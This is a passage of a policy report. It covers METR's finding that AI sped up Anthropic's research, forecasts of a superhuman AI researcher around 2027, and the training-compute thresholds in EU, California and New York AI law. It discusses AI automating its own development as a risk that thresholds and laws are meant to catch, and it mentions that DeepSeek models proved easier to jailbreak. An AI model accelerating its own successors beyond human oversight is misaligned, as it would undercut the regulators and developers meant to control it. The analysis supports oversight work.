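Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

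Anthropic's other reason for withholding the details is that they could help its rivals go faster. This has some force for anyone who worries about a race, since publishing the details could cause the harm that the threshold is meant to prevent. But it doesn't justify withholding them from a government. Mowshowitz would like Congress to ask for the full report.

METR has reason to be careful, since it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. Its conclusion is more credible because the finding went against what its staff had expected. Mowshowitz points out that the team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

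### One jump, or a steeper climb

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, did much better than earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus series. A larger model can score better even if research hasn't sped up, and a company can't move to a larger tier every few months. If size explains the improvement, the pace of progress might later return to its earlier rate.

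dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and let the slope change as well. The points fitted quite well with a slope only 1.63 times the old one. Waiting ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised this to 1.69.

METR's data are evidence against the view that Anthropic took one large step and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased models lie too high for that, although the public models alone could fit it. METR's confidence about training compute also seems to conflict with a jump in size. dprkay suggests that METR may have meant only the change in slope, but outsiders cannot check this because of the redactions.

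The choice makes much less difference over the coming year than it does to a threshold set at exactly twice the old slope. A slope of 1.63 times the old one is about 24 points a year, compared with METR's 29, and the gap of about five points is roughly four months of progress at the old rate.

dprkay does not conclude that METR is wrong about the present. The favoured hypothesis is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached two. That would make the past year less dramatic and the next one more so, because progress would still be speeding up. dprkay also allows that the whole pattern may be noise.

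### Whether the loop feeds itself

A one-time doubling of the pace would be manageable compared with a pace that keeps rising. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that are easy to run together, how soon AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress will keep accelerating after it does. The second depends on a feedback loop with three stages:

1. More capable models do more research labour.
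2. More labour adds up to more total research effort.
3. More effort produces more capable models.

The loop accelerates only if each equal gain in capability takes less time than the last, even with computing power held constant. As a hypothetical example, suppose a ten-point rise in the index multiplies research labour by four. By Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed, total effort rises by 4^0.55, or 2.1 times. If the next ten points need 1.5 times as much effort as the last ten, they take 70% as long, and progress speeds up. If they need three times as much effort because the easy ideas have gone, they take 40% longer, and progress slows down despite the fourfold increase in labour.

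Davidson revised the first stage most, because a moderate rise in capability evidently brought a large rise in labour. The size of that rise is uncertain. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff's average estimate in October was that the company's best internal model helped by a factor of about 12. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Relying on self-reports is risky here, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

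Output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025, but that this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must still have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic suggested for Mythos as very unlikely.

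Cotra derived her tenfold figure from METR's estimate of the pace, so although it is close to the staff polls, it isn't independent evidence that research has sped up. She also assumed that growth in computing power for experiments did not speed up with labour. In Greenblatt's formula, finding methods 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if R&D compute stays on its old trend, but only 2.5 times if compute rises in proportion. Tadepalli's objection therefore weakens both the case for a very strong first stage and the case for METR's 80%.

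At the third stage, Davidson sees slight evidence for faster progress. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, and not from extra effort. Attributing more of the acceleration to this leaves less to attribute to AI's labour. Whichever contributed more, part of the loop is stronger than Davidson had thought.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

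The middle stage is the most disputed. AI may program an idea in an afternoon but still wait weeks for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. On the strongest version of this argument, extra labour is useless without a matching increase in compute, so a sudden influx of AI researchers would mostly be waiting for it.

Davidson thinks METR's findings rule that version out, because the pace doubled while, on Davidson's account, only labour had accelerated. But this inference holds only if compute stayed on its earlier trend. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded its R&D compute alongside its AI labour, the doubling is what someone who believed in the bottleneck would predict. Settling this requires non-public figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power.

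A milder bottleneck is consistent with the evidence so far. If 30% of research time is spent waiting for computers, and AI can't shorten that wait, research can never go more than 3.3 times as fast. A company could double its pace without noticing this limit, then reach it a year later. Davidson considers this kind of bottleneck the most plausible. Some improvements may also work only in very large models, so researchers can't discover or benefit from them until they can afford larger training runs.

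However, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Better researchers can also get more out of the same computers by choosing experiments more carefully or writing faster code. This can shorten waiting time, though nobody has published good evidence of how much.

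Davidson thinks the acceleration might or might not be sustained. Even if it isn't, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could handle that.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

All the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecasters also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

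They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing gain in research speed per point of the index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
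| The project's full model, restricted to runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives a later date if the runs also have to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

The closeness of the dates is less reassuring than it would be if the methods were independent. Nearly all the new evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, through METR's assessment, the company's own chart and its employees' impressions. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest influence. If the pace were 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, AI's part would be only about 1.24, while at the high end it would be 2.6.

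Shortly before, in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had hardly moved and that better modelling had made them somewhat surer. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. When a measurement this uncertain contradicts a model this strongly, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high, and a sensible estimate would usually lie between the two. Cotra's experience with a single twelve-hour time horizon in February is a reason for caution.

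Still, they had good reason to revise their forecast somewhat. Under their model, a speed-up of this size was nearly impossible so soon. METR's staff had also expected much less, but found it likely after eleven weeks with the data. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose measurable predictions had until then come true more slowly than the scenario implied. A government can doubt the February 2027 date and still conclude that it should review a plan built around the 2030s.

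### Seeing the threshold before it has passed

Measuring the pace of progress takes several models, spread over enough time for a change of slope to stand out from the noise. With about a year of data, METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8. With half a year, the interval would have been at least twice as wide, and its lower end would have been close to 1, which means no acceleration. In those six months, a company moving at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in a year.

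Anthropic's own statements followed this pattern. In its public report in August, the company put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in November it decided that it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

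Under the "cannot rule out" standard, the threshold would have been treated as crossed in August. An estimate just below two with a wide margin of error leaves a substantial chance that the true figure is above two, far more than the 5% that justified extra safeguards in the earlier example. Anthropic had applied that standard to biological weapons in 2025 on less evidence.

It is hard to get an earlier warning by lowering the threshold, because the measurements are too rough to reliably distinguish a 1.2-times speedup from no speedup. Going by the two figures that Lifland and colleagues used, AI's speedup of research rose from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 times in November, so a threshold of 1.2 would have given six months' warning. But the company would have had to wait for better data to confirm that it had crossed the threshold, and by then the pace would have risen again.

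Measures of work can give earlier warning than measures of pace, because testers can try a model on research tasks before the whole company depends on it. OpenAI's Critical threshold combines measures of work and pace, with a superhuman research agent as a leading indicator and the fivefold pace as a lagging one. It is hard to choose the level of work, which has to be well short of full automation because Anthropic's pace doubled without it. Sarma and colleagues proposed a trigger of this kind, AI carrying out more than half of AI research. Such a trigger needs tests that the best models can still fail, but Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate by August.

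## Training-compute thresholds in law

Companies' thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated research depend on tests, which nobody can run until a model is at least partly trained. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York wanted developers to know sooner whether the rules would apply to them, so they based their thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The laws set these thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication.

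A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance because it has to reserve the computers before training starts (Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). A company with 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will pass 10^25 operations after about three days and 10^26 after about 29. Developers can't similarly calculate when the model will be able to help a novice make a weapon, because scaling laws predict a model's average error and not its particular abilities.

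California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires officials who review its definitions to aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

### What the laws require

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains.

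In the two American states, the threshold determines who counts as a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to frontier developers with large revenues.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Duties above it | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish the same facts, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
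| Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | The same, and register with the state |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws limits how capable a model may be. SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow a policy that describes their own capability thresholds, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted policies of this kind voluntarily.

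The reasons given for the two numbers are fairly weak. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that 10^25 was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros to train. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced 10^26. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 at the time, and sees no strong technical basis for any of these definitions. Setting a threshold just above the training compute of every existing model does have practical appeal, because it burdens no current product and covers the next generation. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025.

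New York's definition was more elaborate at first. As passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act also required a model's computing to have cost more than $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered some models distilled from larger ones, meaning trained on a larger model's outputs. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, dropped both provisions and adopted California's wording. Registration is already open, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

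Illinois has since enacted a similar law with the same threshold. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses it too. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If enacted, the bill could keep the 10^26 threshold in force while overriding the state laws that now contain it.

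### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token of text, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations per token.

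Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but only 38% of California's.

Some models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released five months later, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds and less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that the model outperformed other open models.

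Developers can know their training compute more easily than anyone else can verify it, because many companies don't publish the inputs needed to calculate it. Outsiders have to estimate it from what they know about a company's chips and how long it used them. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) could cite only analysts' estimates that a few models had passed 10^26.

### Why a fixed number drifts

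Developers keep finding better training methods, so a given ability takes less compute each year. If the requirement falls threefold a year, an ability that first took 10^25 operations takes a ninth of that after two years, or about 10^24. The legal threshold is still 10^25, but a model trained with that much compute is now more capable.

Threefold is close to the best-documented estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by a team mostly from Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

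| Requirement halves every | Fall per year | Operations after two years, starting from 10^25 | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

At the middle rate, an ability that would have taken 10^26 training operations when Biden signed the order takes about 4 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is below even the EU threshold. The estimate is based on how well models released up to 2023 predict text, so it may understate recent progress.

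A different Epoch AI figure is easy to confuse with this one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That cost is what a user pays to get the answers, not what a developer spends on training, and cheaper chips or smaller models can lower it. On one science test, for example, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Someone who applied the 13-fold rate to the EU threshold would conclude that, after two years, 6 × 10^22 operations could achieve what once took 10^25. That figure is nearly twenty times too low if the true rate is threefold a year.

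Distillation also lets a developer produce a capable model with little training compute of its own. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^24. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission's guidelines also count the large model's compute, so the small model is above the EU threshold. California counts the original training run and any later modifications of "a preceding foundation model". Training a new model on another model's answers arguably doesn't modify that other model, so the small model may count for only 5 × 10^24 operations. The EU approach can be hard to apply, because a company that trains on answers from a competitor's public service may not know how much compute the competitor used.

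California and New York count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, but it can add far more ability per operation than further pretraining would, as o3's lead over GPT-4o suggests. A threshold chosen when nearly all compute went into pretraining therefore corresponds to a different level of ability today. Later training also makes the total harder to predict. For example, a model that begins with 6 × 10^25 operations and receives another 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning a year later crosses California's threshold long after its developer planned the model.

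None of these laws counts the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a hundred attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, take about 8 × 10^17 operations, or roughly a fifty-millionth of its training compute. Whether a reasoning model solves a hard problem can depend on those extra attempts, and an attacker who needs only one success can make many of them.

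The threshold meanwhile covers more and more models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these will be well behind the leaders. Critics of California's earlier bill SB 1047 had predicted that a fixed threshold would cover routine models and miss smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

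### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds, including Koessler and her co-authors, do not claim that crossing 10^26 operations proves a model is dangerous. These weaknesses would defeat that claim, but theirs is much weaker. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommends capability tests as a complement. The expert group that advised California before SB 53 thought training compute might be the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

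A compute threshold can be useful despite many false alarms if the next step is cheap. Suppose 30 models cross the threshold, thorough testing costs $1 million per model, and one model turns out to be dangerous. SB 53 counts a billion dollars of damage from a single incident as a catastrophe, so the $30 million spent on testing is worthwhile if finding the dangerous model has more than a 3% chance of preventing one. That a compute threshold covers harmless models is therefore a weak objection if the law requires only testing and reporting, though it would be a stronger one if the law banned every model above the threshold.

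The defence is weaker for models that the filter misses, since nobody has to test them. The Carnegie Endowment's October 2025 analysis gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below 10^26, although in US government tests they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the EU, the Commission can designate such a model individually. SB 53 has no equivalent, and its revenue condition would exempt a developer with small sales from most duties even if its model crossed the threshold.

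### Spending and capability tests

One alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) proposed this, pointing out that American regulators already do it in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. The RAISE Act 2.0, a proposed successor to New York's law, would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. The bill, which sponsors introduced at the end of October, would also let the state limit how much computing power these companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

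A spending threshold has an advantage over a revenue threshold because it covers well-funded companies that haven't released a product yet. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters for automated research. But a company that copies the leaders could reach a dangerous ability while spending far less than a billion dollars. California's expert group warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players".

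Maldonado would rather define frontier models by the capabilities that make them risky, and wants Congress to direct a federal testing centre to write and regularly update the definition. This would track the danger more closely than compute or spending does. However, if the law covers only models that have already shown a dangerous ability, someone has to test models it doesn't yet cover to find out which ones it should. Developers would also learn their obligations late, and a dangerous model could escape the law if testing failed to bring out its abilities. A low compute threshold that triggers tests, with heavier duties for models found to be dangerous, avoids most of these problems.

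### Updating the number

Lawmakers can also keep the compute threshold and change the figure, but they first have to decide whether it should track a dangerous ability or the leading models. A single number can't track both, because it has to fall as training methods improve to keep covering the same ability, and rise as companies train with more compute to keep covering only the leading models. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to keep the definition at the frontier, which favours raising the figure. However, the law also states that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

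The EU can update its figure most easily, because the Commission may amend it through a delegated act without a new law. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation but removed that power from the bill (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first report is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). New York's new office will start recommending updates a year later.

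California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has meanwhile asked for much stronger powers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdowns and the power to cap AI that designs its own successors. Under rules like these, mistakes in deciding which models to cover would have much more serious consequences than under a law that mainly requires disclosure. If the legislature acts on the first review during 2027 and the change takes effect in January 2028, the present threshold will have stood for 27 months since Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, that is long enough for an ability that took 10^26 operations to need only 10^25.
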